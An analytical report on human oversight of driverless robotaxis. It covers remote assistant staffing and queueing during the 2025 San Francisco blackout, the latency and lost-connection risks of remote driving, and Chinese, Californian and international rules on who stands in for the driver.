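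The strongest objection to using remote assistants overseas is that they are harder for American regulators to oversee. An American investigator can visit a centre in Michigan and question its staff, but has no authority to do so in the Philippines, where Waymo also works through outside contractors. Foreign law may govern how those contractors protect data. Waymo replies that it supervises the contractors directly, encrypts its connections and has only staff in the United States handle crashes and deal with the police.

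Waymo also argues that widely separated centres protect the service, because work can move elsewhere if one fails. Its centres in Arizona and Michigan already provide some of that protection. Lower wages are probably another reason for using the Philippines, although Waymo does not mention them in its letter. Markey raised the loss of American jobs at the hearing, which is a legitimate political concern but does not affect whether the advice is good.

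Zoox's federal exemption requires it to keep its remote operators in the United States, which it already did. The condition does not apply to Waymo, which needs no such exemption and is the only company in Markey's survey that uses assistants abroad.

### Who answers for the advice?

Peña told the senators that the Waymo vehicle "is always in charge of the dynamic driving tasks" and that an assistant's guidance is just one more input. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, calls this kind of argument nonsense, because a car is not a legal person and cannot be responsible for anything. He adds that a car is not really in autonomous mode when it "phones a friend".

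Koopman's second point conflicts with the engineering definitions, under which an ADS can receive advice and still perform the whole driving task. His first point is right. Waymo's account explains which part of the system steers the car, but not who should be responsible for the result. In Austin, the ADS did all the driving, and it drove past the bus because a person had given it incorrect information.

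When a passenger tells a human driver that a junction is clear, the driver still has to look, and a court can hold the driver responsible for not looking. An ADS can also check advice, but nobody can fine it or take away its licence. The people who gave the advice or designed the check can therefore still be responsible, even though the ADS could have rejected the advice.

Putting all the blame on the assistant would be unfair, because the company chooses which pictures to show, words the question, sets the time pressure and decides how much weight the ADS gives to the answer. It also chooses the contractor, if there is one. Only the company can correct all of these, which is a good reason to make it responsible for the assistant's mistakes as well as those of the ADS.

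An investigator would still need to know what the assistant saw. Waymo logs every interaction between an assistant and a car, Aurora records its sessions, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens. With such records, an investigator could tell whether an assistant overlooked a clearly visible stop arm or never had a clear view of it.

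## How many cars can one person oversee?

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A commentary on the website Human Progress took this ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, but *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the office of California state senator Dave Cortese, promised that he would end "the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles".

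The ratio of cars to assistants doesn't measure the workload of Waymo's assistants, because they answer requests and don't monitor cars. Their workload depends on how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes.

### What 70 assistants could be doing

Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how much help the assistants give. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet provides about 400,000 rides. If each answer took 30 seconds and the assistants worked without pause, they could give about 1.4 million answers a week, or 3.5 per ride. The same figures are also consistent with assistants giving one answer per hundred rides and spending most of their shifts waiting.

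At most 70 of the 3,000 cars, or 2.3%, can have an assistant's attention at once, so assistants can't supervise every car constantly. Human Progress is right that people are not driving these cars by remote control. But the ratio of assistants to cars doesn't show how many trips would have stalled without a person's help.

Cruise, which stopped running robotaxis after a serious crash in 2023, disclosed more. It told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars asked for help every four to five miles and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars spent 2–4% of their time receiving help. At that rate, 3,000 cars on the road would keep 60 to 120 assistants busy. Waymo's 70 assistants could just cover the lower figure, so its cars may need about as much help as Cruise's did, or far less.

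Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it counts requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. It also said that improvements to its automated driving system have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, but it did not give him the counts.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose, as an invented example, that all 3,000 cars are on the road, each requests help once every two hours, and each answer takes an assistant 30 seconds. The 1,500 requests an hour would take 750 minutes to answer, keeping an average of 12.5 assistants busy. In principle, each assistant could serve 240 cars.

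Requests do not arrive evenly, so the company needs more than 13 people. If requests are random and independent, the formula call centres use for staffing implies that with 20 assistants, about 96% of requests would reach a free person immediately. A company with 70 assistants would seem to have plenty to spare.

Now suppose every car requests help ten times as often. The fleet sends 15,000 requests an hour, but 70 assistants can answer only 8,400, so the backlog grows by 110 a minute. After ten minutes, about 1,100 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait almost eight minutes for a 30-second answer.

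The backlog eventually levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. In this example, that happens when all 70 assistants are working without a break and about 1,320 cars, or 44% of the fleet, are waiting for or receiving an answer. On average, each car then drives for 12 minutes between requests and stops for more than nine minutes at each one.

The 70 assistants can become overloaded with little warning. If requests rise fivefold, most cars will still get a quick answer, but at 5.6 times the normal rate the assistants have no spare time left. Longer answers have the same effect as more requests. If an unfamiliar scene doubles the time an assistant needs for each request, a threefold rise in requests is enough to overwhelm all 70.

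### How busy should an assistant be?

The example assumes that people can work at full speed all the time. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested this assumption in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to urgent new targets while also doing other tasks. The missiles flew themselves, and each person was responsible for 8, 12 or 16 of them.

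With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops markedly once a person is busy more than about 70% of the time. If that limit applied to the 70 assistants in the example, their answers would start to get worse above 5,880 requests an hour. That is about four times the normal rate but well below the rate at which the queue would grow out of control.

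In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Paul Mitchell examined how long drones wait for a person. A drone may wait because its operator is busy with another drone, needs a moment to understand the new situation, or has not noticed that it needs help. When they added these delays to a simulation, the number of drones one person could manage fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed help.

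Waymo avoids much of that last problem because its software assigns each request to an available assistant, but the assistant must still make sense of an unfamiliar street each time. Neither experiment involved cars, so they can't establish a safe number of robotaxis per person, but the 70% limit is still a reason for a company not to plan on keeping its staff busy all the time.

Estimates for cars can be much higher. Robert Hampshire and colleagues calculated in *Beyond Safety Drivers* (2020) that one remote worker could replace 14,840 human drivers if a tenth of vehicles were driverless. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on its assumption about how often a car needs help.

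### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go.

The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, who manages Waymo's driving software, later told city supervisors that the cars got through the early stages without many problems. By evening the cars had reached many more dark junctions and sent many more requests. The assistants fell behind, and cars waited at the junctions for answers.

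During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which acknowledges a "concentrated spike" in requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that the cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so each stopped almost twice on average. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably because it counted stops as cars.

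Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives a timeline from the San Francisco mayor's messages. Waymo was still carrying passengers at 4 p.m. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and directed the cars to pull over or return to their depots in waves. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana confirmed to Lurie that the blocked locations were clear and said her teams had cleared them before 7 p.m.

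Meanwhile, the city's dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. One employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, according to a city spokesperson quoted in Futurism's *Beta Tested*. State law was about to require an answer within 30 seconds. Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed hotline answers. Its emergency specialists are among the 70 people it counts as remote assistants, so a surge can occupy the staff that police and fire services need at the same time.

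At least three Waymos obstructed emergency crews, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders moved at least two of those cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, objected to her crews becoming "a default roadside assistance".

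Those 63 retrievals are only about 4% of the stops. In nearly all the other cases, the car eventually drove on, so these were mainly working cars queuing for an answer. In the Wuhan outage, by contrast, people had to fetch or drive at least some of the cars. California's new rule on reporting immobilisations covers only cars that a person has to drive or retrieve, so a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes while it waits for an answer might never appear in the reports.

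### Why did the queue form?

The published numbers do not fully explain the backlog. The 7,000 crossings average fewer than 1,200 an hour over the six hours from noon until Waymo paused the service. Even if every crossing had needed an answer, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per answer could have handled several times as many.

The requests must therefore have arrived in a much sharper burst, the answers must have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or fewer people must have been available to respond. All three are plausible. Waymo sends each request only to an assistant with the right certification, so some of those on duty may have been unable to help. A car stuck in gridlock may also have sent more than one request from the same junction, and an assistant would need longer to judge a dark, crowded crossing.

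Some robotaxis also could not move until others had, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. If a remote assistant responds to the car at the back first, that car still cannot move until someone helps the car in front. An automated driving system (ADS) that treats each request separately cannot account for this.

Waymo could settle the question with its records, but it has released them reluctantly. Waymo's filing in reply shows that in January an administrative law judge at the state's utilities commission asked how many stops there had been and how long they lasted. The company at first withheld the total as a trade secret, and the judge reprimanded it for doing so, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) also reported the refusal. At the supervisors' hearing on 2 March,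 Waymo still would not disclose how long the cars had obstructed traffic or the ratio of remote staff to cars. It had published the figures of 70 and 3,000 two weeks earlier, but these do not show how many people were working on the night of the blackout.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's response to incidents, admitted at the hearing that "we did not perform well". He said Waymo had not cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The power company had also forecast that power would return sooner than it did. Both are understandable reasons to keep going for an hour or so, but they left hundreds of cars in the area when the queue formed.

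### What would a legal ratio do?

China's Ministry of Transport set a ratio in 2023, two years before the blackout. Its trial guidelines allow fully driverless taxis to use remote safety officers instead of staff on board, with at least one officer for every three cars. The city government must agree, and the taxis must stay within a designated area. Human Progress reports that the requirement has since loosened. The developer Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it expected to have one remote assistant for every 30 cars by the end of that year, so the limit of three evidently no longer applied everywhere.

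In California, Cortese's bill, SB 1246, also began with one remote worker for every three cars. Lawmakers amended this to one for every five, "or higher at all times", according to a legislative analysis. The Assembly Transportation Committee described the same ratio, which covered both remote assistants and remote drivers. Governor Gavin Newsom later signed the bill, which takes effect in July 2028. Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) describes the new law without mentioning a ratio, so lawmakers had probably removed it by then.

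Under the one-to-five rule, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 would have needed 600 remote staff on duty instead of 70. If each person cost $25 an hour and each car made two trips an hour, oversight would add $2.50 to each trip, compared with about 30 cents at Waymo's ratio and $12.50 with a monitor in every car.

Six hundred assistants could easily handle the tenfold surge in the example, but on a normal day each would get a request every 24 minutes and work for 75 seconds an hour. The experiments on safety drivers showed that people do badly at jobs in which almost nothing happens, though a request on a screen is easier to notice than a hazard on the road.

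The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how many requests the cars make per hour, trip or mile, and that it treats remote drivers and remote assistants alike. The foundation is a libertarian think tank that opposes most such mandates, but it is right on both points. A remote driver can drive only one car at a time, while an assistant may finish with a car in seconds. One person for three cars is a sensible limit if that person has to watch all three. For an assistant who only answers requests, it could be too strict on most days but too lax if each answer took several minutes.

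A rule about waiting times would come closer to what matters on the street. A regulator could require a company to answer nearly all requests within, say, 30 seconds, and to prove in a drill that it could do so during a blackout. The safety engineer Philip Koopman called for something similar after the San Francisco failure, telling Reuters, in an article carried by Cyprus Mail, that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

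### More people or fewer requests?

The obvious remedy is to keep more people in reserve. Missy Cummings, who ran the missile experiment, told Reuters that the government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Waymo's centres already share one pool of work, so assistants anywhere can help with a blackout in San Francisco, but a surge in one city can also delay answers in all the others. Staff on call at home would cost less than staff at their desks, but they might arrive after the junctions had jammed.

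Waymo has focused on reducing the number of requests. It introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the blackout, it began sending the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This in effect replaces hundreds of separate requests with one decision about a whole district. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check.

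Riggs is probably right about the jams, but each request that Waymo removes also removes a human check. Even if assistants approve 999 of every 1,000 dark-signal crossings, the one they refuse may be one where a fire engine is coming through the junction. Whether removing requests is worthwhile depends on how often an assistant's answer prevents a mistake and how often it causes one, as it did with the school bus in Austin. Only Waymo has the records to calculate this. There is also a risk in making one decision for a whole district, because if it is wrong, every car there makes the same mistake.

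A company that cuts staff as requests fall can also become less prepared for a surge. Waymo told Markey that it expected requests per mile to keep falling and that its staffing would change accordingly. Suppose that requests in the example fall by 80% and the company cuts its assistants from 70 to 14. On a normal day, the remaining assistants are no busier than before. Then a blackout makes 800 cars each request help every 12 minutes, for a total of 4,000 requests an hour. Seventy assistants could have answered them all, but 14 can answer only 1,680 an hour.

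Priority rules can reduce the harm without adding staff. Waymo has created a triage system for operational problems since the blackout, according to SFCTA. Assistants should help a car that blocks an ambulance before one at a quiet kerb, and a car at the front of a jam before those behind it. But someone or something has to recognise which car is blocking the ambulance, and in San Francisco Waymo learned of at least one such case from the mayor. Also, once all the assistants are busy, moving one car up the queue delays another.

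Companies can also take cars off the road before the queue forms. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time and makes fewer robotaxis available if they are stretched. This is a better safeguard than a fixed ratio because it responds to actual workload, but it works only if the company acts early, because cars already carrying passengers through a blackout will still need help to get out.

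Regulators could instead limit the size of the fleet. Cummings and Koopman favour extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told Axios that self-driving cars should make up no more than 5% of California's ride-hailing vehicles. His cap would protect drivers' jobs, but it isn't based on how many cars a company's staff can help.

A better limit would be based on how many cars in one area could all need help at once. By October 2026 Waymo had about 1,200 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Infobae. If an earthquake made each of them send one request, 70 assistants who took 30 seconds per answer would need almost nine minutes to reach the last car. If Waymo doubled the local fleet without adding staff, the last car would wait about 17 minutes.

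## Can someone drive the car from a distance?

If the automated driving system (ADS) has failed, or has no plan that a remote assistant could approve, someone has to drive the car. In remote driving, that person controls it over a mobile network.

A remote driver may drive for a whole trip, in which case the car needs no ADS, or only for a difficult stretch. Shi and colleagues call the first use continuous remote driving and the second event-based. Hans and Walter see roadworks as a good place for event-based driving. A remote driver can take over a lorry before it reaches the site, without stopping it, and can understand temporary signs and workers directing traffic. But remote driving depends so heavily on the network that the areas where it works may form "islands" with gaps between them.

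### From the camera to the brakes

A remote driving station resembles a driving simulator, with a steering wheel, pedals and several screens. The car carries cameras, a computer that compresses their pictures, and one or more mobile modems. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of the car:

1. A camera records the pedestrian in its next frame. At 30 frames a second, this can take up to 33 milliseconds.
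2. The car's computer compresses the picture, and a modem sends it to a mobile mast.
3. The picture travels through the network to the station, where another computer decodes it and displays it.
4. The remote driver sees the pedestrian and presses the brake pedal.
5. The station sends the pedal's position back to the car.
6. The car's computer checks that the command is genuine, since an intruder might have sent it, and applies the brakes.

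The latency is the total time for every step except the fourth, which is the driver's reaction time. In the companies' letters to Senator Markey, the delays in both directions add up to 380 milliseconds for Motional and about 300 for Waymo's American centres. Most of Motional's delay is in the signal from the car to its staff, probably because video contains far more data than a command. These figures are for remote assistance, but a remote driver's video and commands would travel over similar networks.

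A remote driver needs a usable picture all the time, so a connection that is good on average is not enough. In *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* (2019), Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues measured mobile networks over about 5,200 km of driving. They concluded that remote driving could work on the networks of the time, but that the networks varied too much for it to work everywhere and always. They suggested allowing it only on roads where such measurements had shown the network to be good enough. Newer networks are faster, but a remote driver still has to share them with other users nearby.

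Delay also makes steering harder. The remote driver sees where the car was a moment ago, so each correction arrives late and may be too large. The driver then has to steer back, and the car can start to weave. In *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?* (2019), Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues had 28 people drive in a simulator with different delays. The participants drove noticeably worse with a delay of about 300 milliseconds, roughly what Waymo reported for its American centres.

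### How far does the car travel before it stops?

The stopping distance is

d = v(L + r) + v²/(2a)

where v is the car's speed, L the latency, r the driver's reaction time and a the rate of braking. The first term is the distance the car covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

With a latency of 0.25 seconds, a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 m/s² (firm braking on a dry road), a car at 10 mph (4.47 m/s) travels 5.6 metres before it brakes and 2.0 metres while braking, or 7.6 metres in total. At 65 mph (29.06 m/s), it travels 36.3 metres before it brakes and 84.4 metres while braking, or about 121 metres in total.

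A driver in the car has the same reaction time but no latency. The table's last column gives the remotely driven car's speed at the point where the other car has stopped.

| Speed | Driver in the car | Remote driver | Speed still left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 6.5 m | 7.6 m | 7 mph |
| 30 mph | 31.4 m | 34.8 m | 13 mph |
| 65 mph | 113 m | 121 m | 19 mph |

At 65 mph, the latency adds only about 7 metres, or 6%, to the stopping distance. But a car braking at this rate is still going 19 mph when it is 7 metres from stopping, so if a driver in the car could stop just short of a pedestrian, the remotely driven car would hit that pedestrian at that speed.

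Latency of this size does not rule out remote driving. People's reaction times differ by more than a quarter of a second, so a quick remote driver would stop sooner than a slow driver in the car. But the formula applies only if the remote driver is already watching the road and understands what is happening.

### What a screen leaves out

A remote driver sees only what the cameras cover, while a driver in the car can turn their head and see the whole street in fine detail. In *Effect of Restriction of the Binocular Visual Field on Driving Performance* (1992), Joanne Wood and Rod Troutbeck restricted people's vision as they drove on a closed road circuit. With a visual field of 40 degrees or less, the drivers took longer to complete the course and were worse at noticing signs, avoiding obstacles and steering through narrow gaps.

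More cameras can widen the view, but a wide picture has less detail in each part. If a high-definition picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 100 degrees, an adult standing 100 metres away is about 19 pixels tall. A person with normal eyesight in the driver's seat could see about three times as much detail.

A remote driver also can't feel the car brake, tilt or bump against a kerb. Substitutes for these sensations can help. In *Nonvestibular Motion Cueing in a Fixed-Base Driving Simulator* (2011), Stefan de Groot and colleagues tested eight cheap devices, including a seat belt that tightened under braking and a vibrating seat, in a simulator that did not move. With the devices, people tended to drive more slowly and to keep their lane or stop at the right place more accurately.

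The most serious handicap may be the time a remote driver needs to understand a new scene. For *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. Longer clips helped people place the cars better, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

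At 65 mph, a car travels about 203 metres in seven seconds. If a remote driver took that long to understand the scene and only then noticed a hazard, the car would travel 324 metres between the driver first seeing the picture and the car stopping. If the car is already stationary, the seven seconds cause only a short delay. Taking over early, as Hans and Walter suggest for roadworks, also helps, but the ADS has to recognise the difficulty well in advance.

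### Who drives cars remotely today?

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a robotaxi only after everything else has failed, and at no more than 10 mph. In a letter to Markey quoted by Futurism, Tesla said this lets staff promptly move a car that may be in a "compromising position". Markey found Tesla's refusal to disclose how often this happens "especially concerning" because its staff can take direct control.

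By July 2026, Tesla had reported three crashes with a remote driver in control. Two were the collisions in Austin, with a metal fence at 8 mph and a construction barricade at 9 mph. The third happened in Houston in May 2026, after a robotaxi stopped on a dead-end road. According to Electrek, a remote driver was trying to get the car out when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The Houston crash caused minor damage and no injuries.

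Companies file crash reports only after a crash, so every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, as Electrek points out. Three crashes could be a poor record if Tesla's staff have driven remotely 50 times, or a good one if they have driven remotely 50,000 times.

Such crashes are also easy to miss in the federal data. Tesla's report on the barricade crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a remote driver taking control of the stopped car, but a separate entry lists the ADS as engaged. Tesla first entered a remote operator in the standard field for the driver when it reported the Houston crash.

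Latency probably didn't cause the three crashes. The obstacles were stationary, and at 9 mph a remote driver with the delay in the example could have stopped within 7 metres of noticing one. The remote drivers more likely overlooked the obstacles or misjudged their distance. Someone in the driver's seat might also have hit the tree stump, although they could have got out to look. The low speed reduced the damage each time, which is the best argument for Tesla's 10 mph limit.

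Other developers have been just as cautious, as Waymo's 2 mph tool and Zoox's short recovery drives show. ISO, the international standards organisation, has a standard for remotely supporting slow driverless vehicles on set routes. It includes remote driving only "under very limited conditions".

Vay, the Berlin company where Hans works, uses remote driving for ordinary trips. It has rented out cars in Las Vegas since 2024. A remote driver brings an empty car to the customer, who drives it like any other rental car, and a remote driver collects it afterwards. The remote driver is in control from the start of each empty trip, so nobody has to make sense of an unfamiliar scene during an emergency. Vay also pays the remote driver only for the empty trips. But those trips are in city traffic, so Vay needs a safe response to a lost connection at higher speeds than Tesla's 10 mph.

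### When the connection fails

If a remote driver loses the connection, nobody is driving the car unless an automated driving system (ADS) can take over. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) argues that no company can guarantee an unbroken connection. The connection depends on masts that the car's maker doesn't control and on how many other people are using them. A car with modems on several networks will lose its connection less often, but a large power cut could disable all those networks in one district.

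The car must also decide when to treat the connection as lost. It can detect a lost connection only from missing messages, and if it reacts to every brief gap, it will repeatedly brake unnecessarily. If it waits half a second at 30 mph, it travels nearly 7 metres with no new commands.

The simplest response is then to brake in a straight line. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated what this would mean for the driver behind. They took every moment when one vehicle was following another in drone recordings of real traffic on a straight city street, which gave them about 186,000 starting scenes. In each one, the leading vehicle lost its connection and braked at 3.41 m/s², and the driver behind braked just as hard after a set reaction time.

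If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances are equal. The driver behind therefore needs a gap at least as long as the distance covered during their reaction time. At 50 km/h, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs about 21 metres.

Brettin and colleagues repeated the simulation with the leading car braking half as hard. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision. Where it gives a range, the two figures come from different models of how the driver behind brakes.

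| Reaction time of driver behind | Firm braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 seconds | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2 seconds | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 seconds | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These percentages do not predict how often such crashes would happen, because every scene has a vehicle following behind and many scenes are nearly identical moments from the same pair of vehicles. The highest figures also assume a slow reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which American road designers use as a cautious allowance. But even with a reaction time of 1 second, about one scene in 12 ended in a collision under firm braking. Brettin and colleagues add that drivers behind cannot anticipate the stop, because they cannot see a lost connection as they could a red light or a child in the road.

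Gentle braking protects the driver behind, but the car could hit something ahead because it takes longer to stop. From 50 km/h, the braking distance increases from about 28 metres to about 57. The car may also leave its lane because nobody is steering.

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have proposed a "free corridor" to keep a car that loses its connection from hitting something in front. The remote driver's screen shows the path the car would follow if the connection failed, and the driver must keep that path clear. A long corridor may force the driver to go very slowly on a busy street, while a short one requires the car to brake hard, which increases the risk of being hit from behind. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van can also step into a corridor that looked empty.

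### Should the car have to stop safely by itself?

A robotaxi's ADS might take over when the connection to a remote driver fails, but Brettin and colleagues show why this may not work where the car most needs a remote driver. Suppose a robotaxi reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. It requests a remote driver, who starts steering it past the cones, but the connection fails halfway through and the driver can no longer stop the car. The ADS may still be running, but the car is still outside its ODD. It might stop safely, hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

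If the roadworks were inside the ODD, the ADS could take over, but then it should not have needed a remote driver. Brettin and colleagues conclude that companies should allow remote driving only where the vehicle can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, without a connection. They would apply the same rule to remote assistance.

A system separate from the ADS could perform this manoeuvre, and it would only have to bring the car to a suitable stop, not find a way through the roadworks. In one example, the ADS can drive on a motorway only in dry weather, but the car can still stop safely by itself in rain. A remote driver could therefore take over when it starts to rain. Neither the ADS nor the separate system can cope with snow, so nobody could drive the car remotely in snow, however good the connection was.

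Under this rule, a company would no longer have to prove that the network never fails. A lost connection would interrupt the trip, but the car could still stop safely.

The main drawback is that the stopping system would be hard to build. It would have to work in conditions that the ADS could not handle, and Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that it would itself be a Level 4 system. A company that could build one might prefer to improve its ADS instead. Stopping is still easier than driving on, because the system needs to find people, obstacles and free space but does not have to work out which lane the cones are marking. In a narrow single lane, though, even a perfect stop would block the road.

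The rule would also limit the use of remote driving in situations that an ADS can't handle. Brettin and colleagues allow for possible exceptions, such as moving a passenger out of immediate danger or rescuing people in a natural disaster. Hans, who co-wrote the paper, works at Vay, but this is unlikely to explain the paper's conclusion, since the rule would restrict the kind of service that Vay sells.

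The case for the rule is strongest on fast roads. At 10 mph, a car that brakes at 3.41 m/s² stops within 3 metres, so a low speed limit gives much of the same protection as the rule on a quiet street. It doesn't on a motorway, where a car moving towards the hard shoulder at 10 mph endangers traffic approaching at 65 mph, although it may still be safer than one that stays in the fast lane.

Existing rules only partly follow this reasoning. Guidance from the British Standards Institution recommends that remotely operated vehicles have enough self-driving ability to stop safely when the connection fails. It describes a straight-line stop as "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre" in many situations. Germany's 2025 regulation on remote driving requires a system for the minimal risk manoeuvre, separate from automatic emergency braking, but does not specify what that system must be able to do.

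### What China's new standard requires

Chinese regulators have adopted a similar principle for automated cars. In June 2026, the industry ministry finished drafting a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and invited comments on it from 17 to 24 June, according to the state news agency Xinhua. The draft required the ADS to respond reasonably by itself if communication became unstable or remote assistance failed, and not leave the problem to remote staff, 凤凰网 reported in July.

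The authorities published the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it replaces a voluntary standard from 2024, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, Xinhua reported. The final text covers remote assistance, according to TechNode, but the press summaries do not include the draft's wording on failed connections.

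Sun Hang, who drafted the standard, told Xinhua that a Level 4 system must carry out its minimal risk manoeuvre automatically when necessary, without relying on a driver in the car. The manoeuvre should aim to bring the car to a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. The cars that stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan did not reach such an area, but they may have done what their makers intended. 凤凰网 reports that the lost connection triggered their minimal risk response, which was to stop on the spot.

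SESEC reports that the standard requires a review of the company's safety management, an audit of its safety documents, and independent tests that combine simulation, test tracks and public roads. A tester could cut the connection while a car is in the middle lane of a test track and see where it stops. But a test with one car would not show how a hundred would behave if they all looked for a place to pull over on the same ring road.

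The standard may also leave the roadworks problem unsolved. Sun described Level 4 systems as driving independently within their design conditions. If a remote driver takes a car outside those conditions and the connection fails, a rule about what the ADS must do within them may not help.

Some Chinese cities have added their own rules, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) summarises. Chongqing's law, in force since 1 November 2026, provides for a safety officer to take over a car remotely through a cloud platform, but this would not work if the platform itself had failed. Shanghai's rules, in force since 30 October, require companies to send staff within 15 minutes to a driverless test vehicle that cannot move. The staff can still drive or tow the car if the network is down.

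### Can a remote driver act as an emergency brake?

The fatal crash in Tempe in 2018 shows how little time a remote driver might have. Uber's ADS calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that the car was going to hit the woman. If it had alerted a remote driver at that moment, with a latency of 0.25 seconds and a reaction time of 1 second, the car would have started to brake 0.05 seconds after hitting her. This assumes that the remote driver understood the scene at once, which is very unlikely, given Lu and colleagues' experiment. By contrast, the car's own emergency braking system avoided the woman in most of Volvo's simulations.

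A remote driver who had been watching the road throughout might have saved her. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver in the car would have had two to four seconds to respond. A quarter-second delay would have used up little of that time. The conclusion that a remote driver could not prevent a crash therefore holds for one whom the ADS calls at the last moment, but not for every remote driver.

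Constant remote monitoring is a poor solution for a robotaxi fleet because each car would need its own remote driver. While the ADS was driving, that person would have as little to do as a safety driver in the car and would be just as likely to stop paying attention. They would also have a poorer view of the road and could do nothing if the connection failed.

Remote staff can still prevent a crash when the danger is further away. If an employee learns that an underpass has flooded, they have plenty of time to order a car 30 seconds away to stop. They don't have to judge distances on a screen or react within a second.

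The car has to brake by itself when a danger is only a second or two away. Automatic emergency braking can do this without a connection, although it cannot prevent every collision or drive the car afterwards. It can also correct a remote driver's mistakes. Hans and Walter describe a form of remote driving in which the car checks each command and can override it to avoid a collision. Such a system might have stopped the two Teslas in Austin before they reached the fence and the barricade.

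## Whom does the law put in the driver's place?

Suppose a robotaxi's automated driving system (ADS) misreads a red light as green and drives through the junction. The ADS classified the light with high confidence, so it sends no request for help, and no remote assistant is connected to the car. If a person had been driving, the police could have fined them and put points on their licence. For a driverless car, the outcome depends on the country and sometimes on the city.

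We can compare the laws by asking who is responsible for how the car drives, whether a named person must be reachable during the trip, what that person must be able to do, and who pays or faces punishment when something goes wrong.

### The international duty to have a driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty of 1968, sets common traffic rules for its member countries. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Germany and Britain are members. The United States and Japan belong instead to a treaty signed in Geneva in 1949, which also requires a driver.

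The members of the Vienna Convention have relaxed this duty twice. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 accepted systems that influence the driving if they met UN technical rules or if the driver could override them, but the car still needed a driver. Article 34 *bis*, in force since 14 July 2022, treats that requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an ADS that complies with a country's technical rules and its laws on operating such vehicles.

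The article does not name a substitute for the driver, so each country can choose its own. It applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle meets, so a robotaxi that is legal in Germany must also satisfy French law before it can cross into France.

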